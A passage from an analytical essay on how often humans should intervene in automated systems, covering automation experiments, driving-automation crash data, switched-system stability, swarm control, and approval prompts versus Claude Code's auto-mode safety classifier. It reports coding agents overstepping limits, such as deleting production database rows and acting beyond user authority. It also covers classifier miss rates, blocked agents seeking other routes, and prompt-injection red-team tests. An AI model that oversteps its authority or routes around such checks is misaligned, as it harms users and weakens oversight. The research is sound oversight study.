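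Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test because the valve had failed, not the procedure system. They said a more automated aid that keeps working could well help a crew deal with a fault elsewhere. Skraaning and Jamieson point out that the stuck valve also prevented the automation from going on to the next step. They argue that researchers define automation failure too narrowly, since real accidents often begin with a bad sensor or a hidden interaction between systems. The experiment resembles many real emergencies, but it doesn't show what happens when an automated aid gives a crew wrong instructions.

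The measure of awareness is harder to defend. After each scenario, operators rated how important various process parameters had been, and the experimenters compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Skraaning and Jamieson answer that no awareness measure has been validated enough for this industry, and that the fault recurred throughout the scenario, so operators were not recalling an isolated event. Even so, ratings made after a scenario are a poor measure of what a crew knew when the valve stuck, so they are weak evidence that automation improves awareness.

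Eight crews is also a small sample, so the experiment could have missed a real effect on performance. Skraaning and Jamieson report that they added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect, with p-values of 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for task performance. They put the power of this analysis at 94%, which makes a large effect unlikely, though power depends on the size of the effect researchers are looking for. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off.

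The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight. Skraaning and Jamieson suggest that the operators may have reported more problems because they were unfamiliar with the new automation or disliked it.

Skraaning and Jamieson also quote Shayne Loft, a co-author of the air traffic experiment, on a weakness of such research, including his own. Experimenters usually make automation fail at random a fixed number of times, so participants can learn only how often it fails. In aviation and defense, Loft has seen that automation's reliability depends on the situation, so experienced people can predict when they will need to step in. Laboratory studies may therefore underestimate how predictable automation is to people who use it every day.

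The lumberjack effect is well supported for novices doing simple tasks but uncertain for trained crews. Neither body of evidence shows that performance is generally worst at intermediate levels of automation.

### Three kinds of automated driving

Cars provide evidence from ordinary use on a far larger scale. Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to intervene, much like the operator of Uber's test car in Tempe. Conditional automation lets the driver look away under certain conditions but may then signal the driver to take over. A driverless car needs no one on board ready to drive, and it must reach a safe state by itself if something goes wrong.

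The argument about handoffs applies most clearly to conditional automation, but the crash studies described below cover only partial automation and driverless cars.

### Crashes in partly automated cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group, and its partner, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), have compared cars that have partial automation with similar cars that don't. Many cars have both partial automation and crash avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking, that act only in an emergency. As IIHS (2024) explains, the comparison has to separate the two.

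HLDI studied insurance claims for damage that drivers caused to other vehicles. Claim rates for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 were 8% lower if the car had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Nissan's partial automation system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. For BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017, claim rates were 13% lower with the same emergency features, and 25% lower if the car also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Adding lane centering, which combines with these features to make partial automation, made no significant difference.

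Insurance claims include many minor collisions on roads where drivers seldom use partial automation. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) therefore studied police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states, including only the types of crash the systems might prevent. Her main analysis covered highways and other limited-access roads. For the Rogue, she found the following reductions in crashes where the car struck the vehicle ahead, compared with Rogues that had no crash avoidance features.

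| Equipment on the Nissan Rogue | Reduction in front-to-rear crashes |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic emergency braking | 49% |
| The same, with adaptive cruise control | 54% |
| ProPILOT Assist partial automation | 62% |

The benefit in the last figure probably comes from something about these cars or their drivers other than partial automation, because Cicchino found a similar benefit on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers would rarely use the system. Headlights are one possible explanation, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones, and the gap in crash rates was widest in the dark. For BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect of partial automation on crashes in which the car left its lane. She did not compare front-to-rear crashes, because the BMWs with partial automation also had a better emergency braking system.

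The claim about the middle of the scale would predict that partial automation causes crashes, but these studies give no evidence that it does. They also give no convincing evidence that it prevents them. The studies could easily miss a harmful effect, because neither data set shows whether the system was on during a crash. For example, if drivers used partial automation for a fifth of their highway miles, and it raised crash risk by 50% while it was on, the overall highway crash rate would rise by only 10%.

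Comparing miles with the system on and off would avoid this dilution but could introduce a larger error. Cicchino notes that in 2021, interstates carried 26% of the miles Americans drove and had 10% of the crashes. Crashes were therefore about three times as common per mile on other roads. A system that drivers used only on interstates would appear to prevent two-thirds of crashes even if it had no effect on safety.

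Better design, such as closer monitoring of the driver, might also improve the results. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated 14 partial automation systems on how well they prevented misuse and kept drivers attentive. Eleven were poor, two were marginal and one was acceptable. The Nissan and BMW systems in the crash studies were also several years old. Their record is evidence about partial automation with weak safeguards.

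### Crashes in driverless cars

Waymo's driverless cars have a much better crash record than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), compared 56.7 million driverless miles with police-reported crash rates for human drivers. According to Human Progress's summary, the cars had 96% fewer intersection crashes with reported injuries, 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists.

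A later Waymo update covers 220 million miles through March 2026. According to EVwire's *Waymo safety update 220 million miles 94 percent fewer crashes*, the cars had 45 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. This implies about three such crashes instead of 48. If these crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their expected number is 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of between 82% and 99%. For all crashes with injuries, the update reports a reduction of 82%, or 707 crashes. That implies about 155 crashes instead of 862, and the interval for the reduction is narrower, from 79% to 85%. Both intervals treat the human crash rate as exact, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

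Independent studies matter because Waymo has an interest in the results. An IIHS study of Waymo published in July 2026 found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, close to the company's figure, according to Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, though differences in which crashes are reported to police may explain part of the gap.

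### Why the two records don't settle the question

The studies of partial automation and of Waymo use different baselines, so comparing their results doesn't establish that full automation makes driving safer and partial automation doesn't. Cicchino compared cars of the same model and tried to separate the effect of partial automation from that of emergency braking. The Waymo studies compare its cars with human drivers in general, many of whose vehicles lack emergency braking.

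IIHS found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, or 9 times for every 100 such crashes by people. If none of those people had emergency braking, and it would have helped them as much as it seemed to help Rogue drivers, having it would have cut their 100 crashes to 51. Waymo's 9 would still be 82% lower. A lack of emergency braking among the human drivers therefore can't explain most of Waymo's advantage in this type of crash, although this rough calculation applies an effect from highways to cars that do much of their driving on city streets.

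The vehicles and roads differ too. The Rogue's emergency braking and cruise control relied on radar, while Waymo's cars use radar, many cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A driverless car with the Rogue's sensors would probably do much worse than Waymo's. The partial automation comparison covers privately owned cars, mainly on highways, while a company maintains and monitors Waymo's fleet.

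Waymo's cars also operate under much firmer scope limits than the Nissan and BMW systems, which did not use GPS to restrict drivers to suitable roads. Waymo decides where its cars may go and can suspend the service when conditions are bad. Through June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, all in five metropolitan areas, according to Waymo. This record supports combining few handoffs with firm scope limits, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from each. It also doesn't support letting cars drive themselves without limits on where they can go.

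A fair comparison would vary only the person's role. The car, sensors, software, streets, times of day, weather and definition of a crash would all stay the same. For example, Waymo could randomly assign its cars to drive with or without an operator supervising from behind the wheel. It would need to test both arrangements in a small, familiar area and in a larger one to separate the effect of limiting where the cars drive.

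Even Waymo would need around three years to run such a test. Its cars had about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles in the March 2026 update. At that rate, two groups of cars would each have to drive more than 300 million miles to give an 80% chance of detecting a 25% difference between them, and the whole fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. Counting hard braking and near misses could give an answer sooner. The test should also record delays, because crash counts would not include most of the disruption that Waymo's cars caused during the San Francisco power cut.

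## How the frequency and timing of human intervention affect stability

A person who intervenes more often in an automated task may also intervene less carefully, because each decision gets less attention. Researchers can't easily separate these two effects in experiments with people, but they can with control theory, the mathematical study of how to steer a system toward a desired state. They can keep the quality of every decision the same in a calculation and change only how often control switches between controllers. A controller is whatever chooses the next action, whether a person or a program. It makes a system stable if the system settles back to the desired state after a disturbance.

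### How two good controllers can fail together

Suppose two numbers, a and b, measure how far a system is from where it should be, so the desired state is (0, 0). At each step, the controller in charge multiplies the state by its own matrix:

A₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and A₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

Controller 1 therefore turns (a, b) into (2b, 0), and controller 2 turns (a, b) into (0, 2a). If either controller stays in charge, it brings any state to (0, 0) within two steps. The table shows what happens if they take turns instead.

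| Step | Controller 1 throughout | Controller 2 throughout | Taking turns, controller 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 8) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (16, 0) |

When the two controllers alternate at every step, the error quadruples every two steps, although each controller does exactly what it would do alone. Each one first moves an error from one position to the other, doubling it, and removes it in the next step. Control always switches between these two steps, so the error is never removed. The dwell time is the shortest time that one controller stays in charge before control switches. A dwell time of two steps would make this system stable, because the controller in charge could finish removing the error and bring the state to zero.

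An unstable system can still be predictable. Anyone who knows the starting state and the order of the controllers can calculate every later state in the table. But the growth magnifies any error in the observer's information. If the observer assumes a starting state of (1, 0) and the true one is (1.01, 0), the forecast for the tenth step is off by about 10.

Irregular switching makes forecasting harder. Suppose controller 1 has just acted and left the state at (1, 0), and control then changes hands with probability s at each step. Every change doubles the error, and the first step without a change removes it. After n steps, the error is therefore 2ⁿ with probability sⁿ and otherwise zero, so its variance is:

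(4s)ⁿ − (2s)²ⁿ

After ten steps, the variance is 1,023 if s is 0.5 but only about 0.0001 if s is 0.1. All of it comes from not knowing which controller is in charge, as in the second term of the variance formula for an unknown mode. The variance disappears if control changes at every step, because the growth is then certain.

### How slow switching has to be

A strict dwell time forbids two quick corrections in a row, even if a long quiet period follows. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that a looser rule can be enough. It limits the number of switches N in any period of length T:

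N ≤ N₀ + T/τ

Here τ is the average dwell time, and N₀, the "chatter bound", allows a burst of extra switches. If τ is ten minutes and N₀ is 3, control can switch up to nine times in an hour, and several of those switches can come close together.

The main theorem applies to linear systems, in which the state's rate of change is a matrix times the state. If every controller makes the system stable when used alone, and the same minimum rate of decay holds for all of them, then a long enough average dwell time guarantees stability, whatever the chatter bound. Hespanha and Morse extended the result to some nonlinear systems.

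The proof gives each controller a measure of the distance from the desired state, known as a Lyapunov function. While a controller is in charge, its measure V shrinks at a rate of at least 2λ. When control switches, the new controller's measure of the same state may be larger, but by no more than a factor μ. After time T and N switches, V is therefore at most μᴺe^(−2λT) times its starting value. Substituting the limit on N shows that V shrinks in the long run if:

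τ > ln μ / (2λ)

For example, if μ is 4 and V shrinks at a rate of 10% per minute, an average dwell time of 14 minutes is enough. However, a burst of three extra switches could temporarily multiply V by as much as 64. The theorem guarantees that the system eventually settles, but a user who needs it to stay within narrow limits also has to keep the bursts small.

The average time between switches can also hide bad timing. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) describes a system that is stable if each of two controllers always stays in charge for at least 2.1 units of time. When the system alternated between about 1.1 units of one controller and 4.7 of the other, the error grew by more than 9% in each cycle, even though the average stay was 2.9 units. One controller moved the state along a slowly shrinking ellipse,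 and the switch always came when the state was near its farthest point from the center. A longer average dwell time would make this system stable again, as Hespanha and Morse's theorem requires. Still, the example shows that the number of interventions per hour is not enough to judge their effect.

### When switching is the remedy

The results so far assume that each controller works well alone. But according to Hespanha and Morse, engineers usually need to switch between controllers because they lack an accurate model of the process and no single controller could guarantee both stability and good performance.

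Switching can even stabilize a system that neither controller could stabilize alone. Suppose a system has two errors, a and b. At each step, one controller doubles a and divides b by four, while the other divides a by four and doubles b. Either controller alone would let one error grow forever, but if they alternate at every step, both errors halve every two steps. The danger here is switching too rarely, because an error of 1 grows to 1,024 if the controller that doubles it stays in charge for ten steps. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) shows that a system can be stable even if it spends more time in unstable modes than in stable ones.

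A compulsory wait before each intervention can therefore be dangerous. Hespanha and Morse warn that in a nonlinear system, keeping a controller in charge for a fixed time can let the state grow without limit before that time is up. They analyze a different rule, in which a supervising program scores the recent errors associated with each controller and switches only if the current score is worse than the best alternative by a margin h. With m controllers, the rule guarantees an average dwell time of:

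τ = log(1 + h) / (2λm)

In this formula, λ sets how quickly old errors lose their weight. Raising the margin from 10% to 50% makes the guaranteed average about four times as long, but the program can still replace a badly failing controller at once. A human supervisor could apply the same idea by tolerating small imperfections and stepping in when another course of action is clearly better.

### Letting a robot swarm settle

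In a robot swarm, each robot follows simple rules, and the group's behavior emerges from their interactions. The robots need time to agree on a direction after a command, and another command can interrupt them. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for the benefit of leaving a swarm alone while it settles. Robotics researchers had previously concentrated on neglect tolerance, the time an operator can leave a robot alone before its performance gets worse. That decline gives the operator a reason to return quickly.

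A companion paper, *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), describes an experiment in which 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around a field 100 meters square to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at the same time, so the swarm had to stay together. Each robot received heading commands with a random error. It then adjusted its heading every two seconds to the average of its own and its neighbors' headings, which gradually aligned the swarm. A new heading command reintroduced these errors.

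Each participant worked under three conditions: without delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted the robots' positions.

| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands sent | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |

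With the delay, operators could not see a command take effect for 20 seconds. They sent about a third fewer commands, and the swarm held together better, which supports the idea that it needed time to settle. But the operators also found fewer targets. The experimenters did not assign anyone to wait, so the results do not separate any benefit of waiting from the harm done by out-of-date information.

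When operators had a predictive display to help them work with a delay, they sent about a third fewer commands than they did without a delay. They found one fewer target, but this difference was not statistically significant. The extra commands sent without a delay may therefore have added little, but the experiment doesn't show that waiting improves a search.

Operators also used the time between commands differently. They could order the robots to spread out or draw together, and those who did so after most heading commands covered more ground but steered less accurately. Those who seldom did so gave the robots more time to agree on a heading. Walker and colleagues saw no difference in how many targets the groups found, so the best time for a command depended on the operator's goal.

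Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, formally defined neglect benevolence. They proved that it exists in a class of linear systems and provided an algorithm for calculating the best time to give a command. A swarm moving toward one goal can sometimes reach a new goal sooner if the operator waits before sending the new command.

An invented example with a single robot shows how this can happen. The robot moves toward a goal 10 meters away at a speed of 10% of the remaining distance per second. The operator now wants it to go to a point 6 meters away on the same line. If she changes the goal immediately, the robot slows down as it approaches the new point and takes 41 seconds to get within 10 centimeters of it. If she waits to change the goal until the robot reaches the 6-meter point, it moves faster, arrives in about 9 seconds,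 and stops there.

The benefit depends on precise timing. If the operator changes the goal after 15 seconds, the robot has gone too far and must come back, for a total of 44 seconds. Someone who doesn't know when the operator will act therefore can't tell whether the robot will need 9 seconds or more than 40. If the new goal were behind the robot, any wait would only waste time.

In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing* (2015), Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues had people redirect a swarm from one formation to another. They found that people could learn to approximate the best timing, and that displays could help by showing the quantities on which the robots were reaching agreement. Calculating the best time exactly is complex because it requires knowing how long the swarm would take to settle after commands given at many different moments. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in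 Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, suggests a practical estimate based on the time since the last command, how closely the swarm is following the intended direction, and how well it is holding together.

### How often operators should replan

Frequent intervention can also do harm by using up a person's attention. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, studied operators who each supervised several simulated uncrewed vehicles of different types. An automated planner proposed schedules, which the operator could accept, reject or try to change. The system prompted operators to consider a new schedule every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, but they could replan whenever they liked. Each time they replanned, they had to compare the proposed schedule with the current one, even if they then kept the current one.

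More frequent prompts increased the operators' workload and lowered the performance of the whole system. If each comparison took 10 seconds, an operator who responded to every prompt would spend a third of her time on comparisons at the 30-second interval and about 8% at the 120-second interval. The more frequent prompts would therefore leave her less time to identify targets.

At least a third of operators ignored the intervals at which the system prompted them to replan, and operators generally could not wait the full 120 seconds. Those who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly increased their workload and reduced the vehicles' performance. Operators who worked with the planner did better, so the result isn't simply that people should respond less.

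*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) describes a follow-up experiment that gave people more control over the prompts. Each of 29 operators completed three 15-minute sessions, each starting with one of the same three intervals. They could then set any interval from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off, and they adjusted the interval in 62% of sessions. Sessions that started with prompts every 30 seconds had the fewest targets found and the least time spent tracking them. Operators destroyed the largest number of hostile targets when prompts started at 45 seconds, so the longest interval was not best on every measure.

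However, the average time between actual replans did not differ significantly among the three starting intervals, so the number of replans can't explain the poorer results at 30 seconds. Alerts might have distracted operators even when they did not respond, but the experiment did not test this. Letting operators adjust the prompts did remove the difference in workload.

Frequent prompts made operators more alike in how often they replanned, which counts directly against the claim that more frequent contact makes people less predictable. The standard deviation of their average replanning interval was 6.5 seconds when prompts started at 30 seconds and 13 seconds when they started at 120. An observer could have forecast how often operators would replan more accurately with frequent prompts, even though the missions went worse.

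Later evidence also makes the effect on performance less certain. Clare's thesis, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), discusses an experiment in which 31 operators flew ten-minute missions with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds. At the shorter interval, they were busy more than 70% of the time for almost the whole mission, but performance did not differ significantly between the two intervals. In another set of missions, the best performers intervened more often than the worst, which Clare attributes to their adjusting faster to the planner's weaknesses. Skilled operators might also perform well and intervene often for other reasons, so this comparison doesn't establish that the extra interventions helped.

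The vehicles in these experiments kept following their last approved plan while the operator considered a new one, so a late answer did not halt them the way it would at an approval gate. The experiments are therefore better evidence about interruptions and workload than about waiting for consent. The value of human help also varies by task. *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2012) found that it did not significantly improve tasks that needed precise and rapid calculation.

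### What carries over to AI agents

A programmer who takes over a half-finished repair can read the agent's plan and complete it, whereas controller 2 in the switching example always applies the same matrix. She can also notice that her interventions are making things worse and change her approach. So we can't use a theorem about linear controllers to decide how often she should intervene, and we can learn how well a language model copes with work split over many turns only by testing it directly.

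An approval prompt is a switch only if the programmer changes the course of the work by refusing, editing the command or giving new instructions. If she consents, the agent continues with the same plan. Users of Claude Code approve the great majority of its prompts. Dwell-time theory is therefore more relevant to how often people redirect an agent than to how often the agent asks for consent.

Most software tasks can also wait safely while a person decides, as the unfinished repair does when the programmer is in a meeting. These tasks avoid much of the danger that the switching example illustrates.

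Frequent intervention can be risky when a system keeps changing in response to an earlier action, because a correction has to allow for changes that have not happened yet. If an agent lowers a shop's prices, customers may respond over several days. A manager who reverses the change after an hour has seen only a small part of its effect, and if she changes the prices again the next morning, she can no longer tell which prices led to which sales.

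Delayed information can make a person repeat a correction that is already under way. Suppose a website needs ten more servers, and new servers take five minutes to start. A manager who checks every minute, and orders ten more each time because none have started, will have ordered 50 by the time the first ten start. If she checked every five minutes, she would order ten. Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, found a condition that guarantees stability when both the feedback and the switching signal arrive late, and that requires short enough delays and a long enough average dwell time (the time between switches). Speeding up feedback can therefore be an alternative to intervening less often.

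Multi-step plans most resemble the switching example, because the state partway through can look worse than the state at the start. Suppose an agent is renaming a function that appears in 12 files. After it has changed five, the program no longer runs. A programmer who takes over at that point may repair the program by restoring the old name, and the agent may then start renaming again. Either could have produced a working program alone. Together they may never finish the job, although the errors need not double as they do in the switching example.

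If the programmer instead lets the agent complete all 12 changes in a separate copy, she can judge the finished result and still reject it. Waiting is reasonable because any damage is confined to the copy. But if the agent is deleting customer records, she should stop it at once, even in the middle of a plan.

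## Approval prompts for AI agents

A permission prompt lets a programmer stop a harmful action before it starts, but only if she notices that the action is harmful. Premise 3 holds that handoffs add more uncertainty than human correction removes, so it depends partly on how many harmful actions people catch at these prompts. Coding agents provide good evidence on this because their developers can count the prompts and the users' answers.

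### From a person's approval to a classifier's

In Claude Code's Manual mode, users can set rules that allow or forbid particular commands in advance. The software checks these rules before prompting for approval, so users usually see a prompt only when no rule covers the command.

In auto mode, the classifier takes the place of most of these prompts. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the order in which the software decides:

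1. The user's own rules apply first, but auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. The agent can read files and edit most files in its working directory without review.
3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for another route.
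5. After repeated blocks, the software goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once she approves an action.

The classifier has two stages, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the action before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic's staff were using, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed, from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions.

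The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This makes it harder for the agent's arguments, or hostile text on a web page, to influence the decision.

Auto mode's behavior also depends on conditions that users may not see. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to upload code, but the instruction exists only in the conversation and can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. A permanent rule avoids this problem. When no one is available to answer a prompt, repeated blocks don't trigger a request for human review. The blocked action doesn't run, and the agent continues with its other work.

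### A test with one dangerous command

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Careless users might do this, but so would attentive users if nearly every command were safe. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but some of these rejections may reflect disagreement with the approach rather than concern about danger. An experiment to measure attention needs prompts with a known right answer.

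Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

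| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, but it would have required a prompt for every action. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

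Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each one for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. The agent caused serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

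Two outside groups tested auto mode with attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, and the miss rate of auto mode's classifier fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack three Claude models in auto mode with hostile instructions hidden in the material they read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

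### Two dangerous actions in 200

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in a session, two of them dangerous, and a check covers all 200. The table uses the catch rates from the tester study and assumes that catching one dangerous action doesn't affect the chance of catching the other.

| Who checks, and when | Catch rate | Dangerous actions that pass, on average | Chance that at least one passes |
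|---|---|---|---|
| Person, study average | 13.6% | 1.73 | 98% |
| Person, both early in the session | 17% | 1.66 | 97% |
| Person, one early and one late | 17% and 5% | 1.78 | 99% |
| Person, both after 50 prompts | 5% | 1.90 | 99.8% |
| Classifier | 89% | 0.22 | 21% |

The study average probably overstates the share of dangerous actions the person catches in a session this long, because three-quarters of the prompts come after the fiftieth. If she catches 17% of dangerous actions among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, and dangerous actions are equally likely at any point, she catches 8% overall.

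A person who sees fewer prompts might therefore catch more dangerous actions. Suppose two of an agent's 200 actions are dangerous. A reviewer who checks all 200 and catches 8% of the dangerous ones would stop 0.16 on average. If software could pick out the ten riskiest actions, including both dangerous ones, and she caught 17% of those, she would stop 0.34. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model, not a study of people. In the model, the reviewer tires, and sending her more actions can make the system less safe.

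These figures measure safety, not predictability. An observer who knows that the session contains exactly two dangerous actions can predict the tired reviewer's decisions very well, because she will probably approve both. In practice, the observer doesn't know how many there will be. Suppose the number follows a Poisson distribution across sessions, with a mean of two. The number that pass the check then also follows a Poisson distribution, so its variance equals its mean, which is 2 with no check, 1.73 with a person who catches 13.6%, and 0.22 with the classifier.

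At these rates, human approval removes about 14% of the variance in the number of dangerous actions, and the classifier removes 89%. This supports premise 3, because approval prompts add uncertain delays but correct little here. The conclusion would reverse if reviewers caught 90% of dangerous actions.

### Why people approve dangerous commands

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets in a visual search when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who search for rare targets look at fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there and become less willing to report a target. The effect also occurs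 in trained radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. A programmer approving commands reads a line of text instead of searching an X-ray image, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but she has the same reason to expect that the next command is harmless.

Habituation is a second cause. Earlier research on security dialogs found that people pay less attention to a warning after they have seen it many times. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites this research and draws on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners. It concludes that permission systems should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with habituation, though testers may also have learned during the session that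 the agent's commands were usually fine.

Many users respond by removing the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

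The third cause is trust in automation that is usually right. An agent's proposal serves as a recommendation, and people tend to accept automated recommendations even when they are wrong (automation bias). The out-of-the-loop problem can also make a bad proposal harder to spot. The tester study can't separate trust from habituation or rarity, because all three effects grow stronger as harmless prompts accumulate.

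People block a much larger share of unwanted actions in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which seven went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the unwanted actions, over four times the rate in Anthropic's study. Research on rare targets and habituation would predict this difference, because the unwanted actions were common, the session was short and the prompts described each action in plain language. But the two studies also used different people and tasks.

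Yan's other results suggest that fewer prompts alone don't make people careful. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions itself and sent the other ten to the participants, who blocked 53.9% of the unwanted ones. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask", saw 10.9 prompts on average and blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions. Participants in this group had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, and their rules had allowed the other 15.

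### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run longer, so the company had an interest in the result. With 1,053 testers, the 95% interval for the human catch rate runs only from about 12% to 16%, so sampling error is small. But the testers were working in an environment Anthropic had set up for the study, and people with nothing to lose may approve deletions they would refuse on their own computers. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which favors a classifier with a long list of dangerous operations to block.

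The comparison of real sessions is weaker. Users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen Manual because the work was risky. Anthropic also looked only at sessions its safety systems had flagged, not at a random sample. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of them with serious harm, and the systems flag 100 Manual sessions and 250 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones. The rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6% in Manual and 2.4% in auto, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic did not report what share of each mode's sessions its systems flagged.

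Independent tests of auto mode have used harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to cancel old jobs on a shared cluster. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions (81%) that affected something outside the user's authority, partly because 51 of the 115 were file edits in the working directory, which the classifier doesn't review. The classifier missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did review.

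*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same requests with newer models. The classifiers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. In 132 of 143 cases, neither the request nor the output of the agent's tools contained the rule that the action broke. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files without saying that she meant only her own. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the classifiers approved between 8% and 26% of the same actions and also blocked fewer legitimate ones.

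A human reviewer may have an advantage here, because the programmer knows whose files she meant even if she didn't say so. Neither team tested people on these requests, so we don't know whether she would notice the mistake, and a prompt that shows only a file's name may not tell her who owns it. But the 89% in Anthropic's study measures how well the classifier recognizes obviously dangerous commands, so it is a poor guide to how well the classifier can infer an unstated limit.

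The classifier is also less consistent than a fixed rule. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 unauthorized actions to Claude Code's classifier on three occasions, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. A rule that forbids a particular command blocks that command every time, so users can predict its effect more easily.

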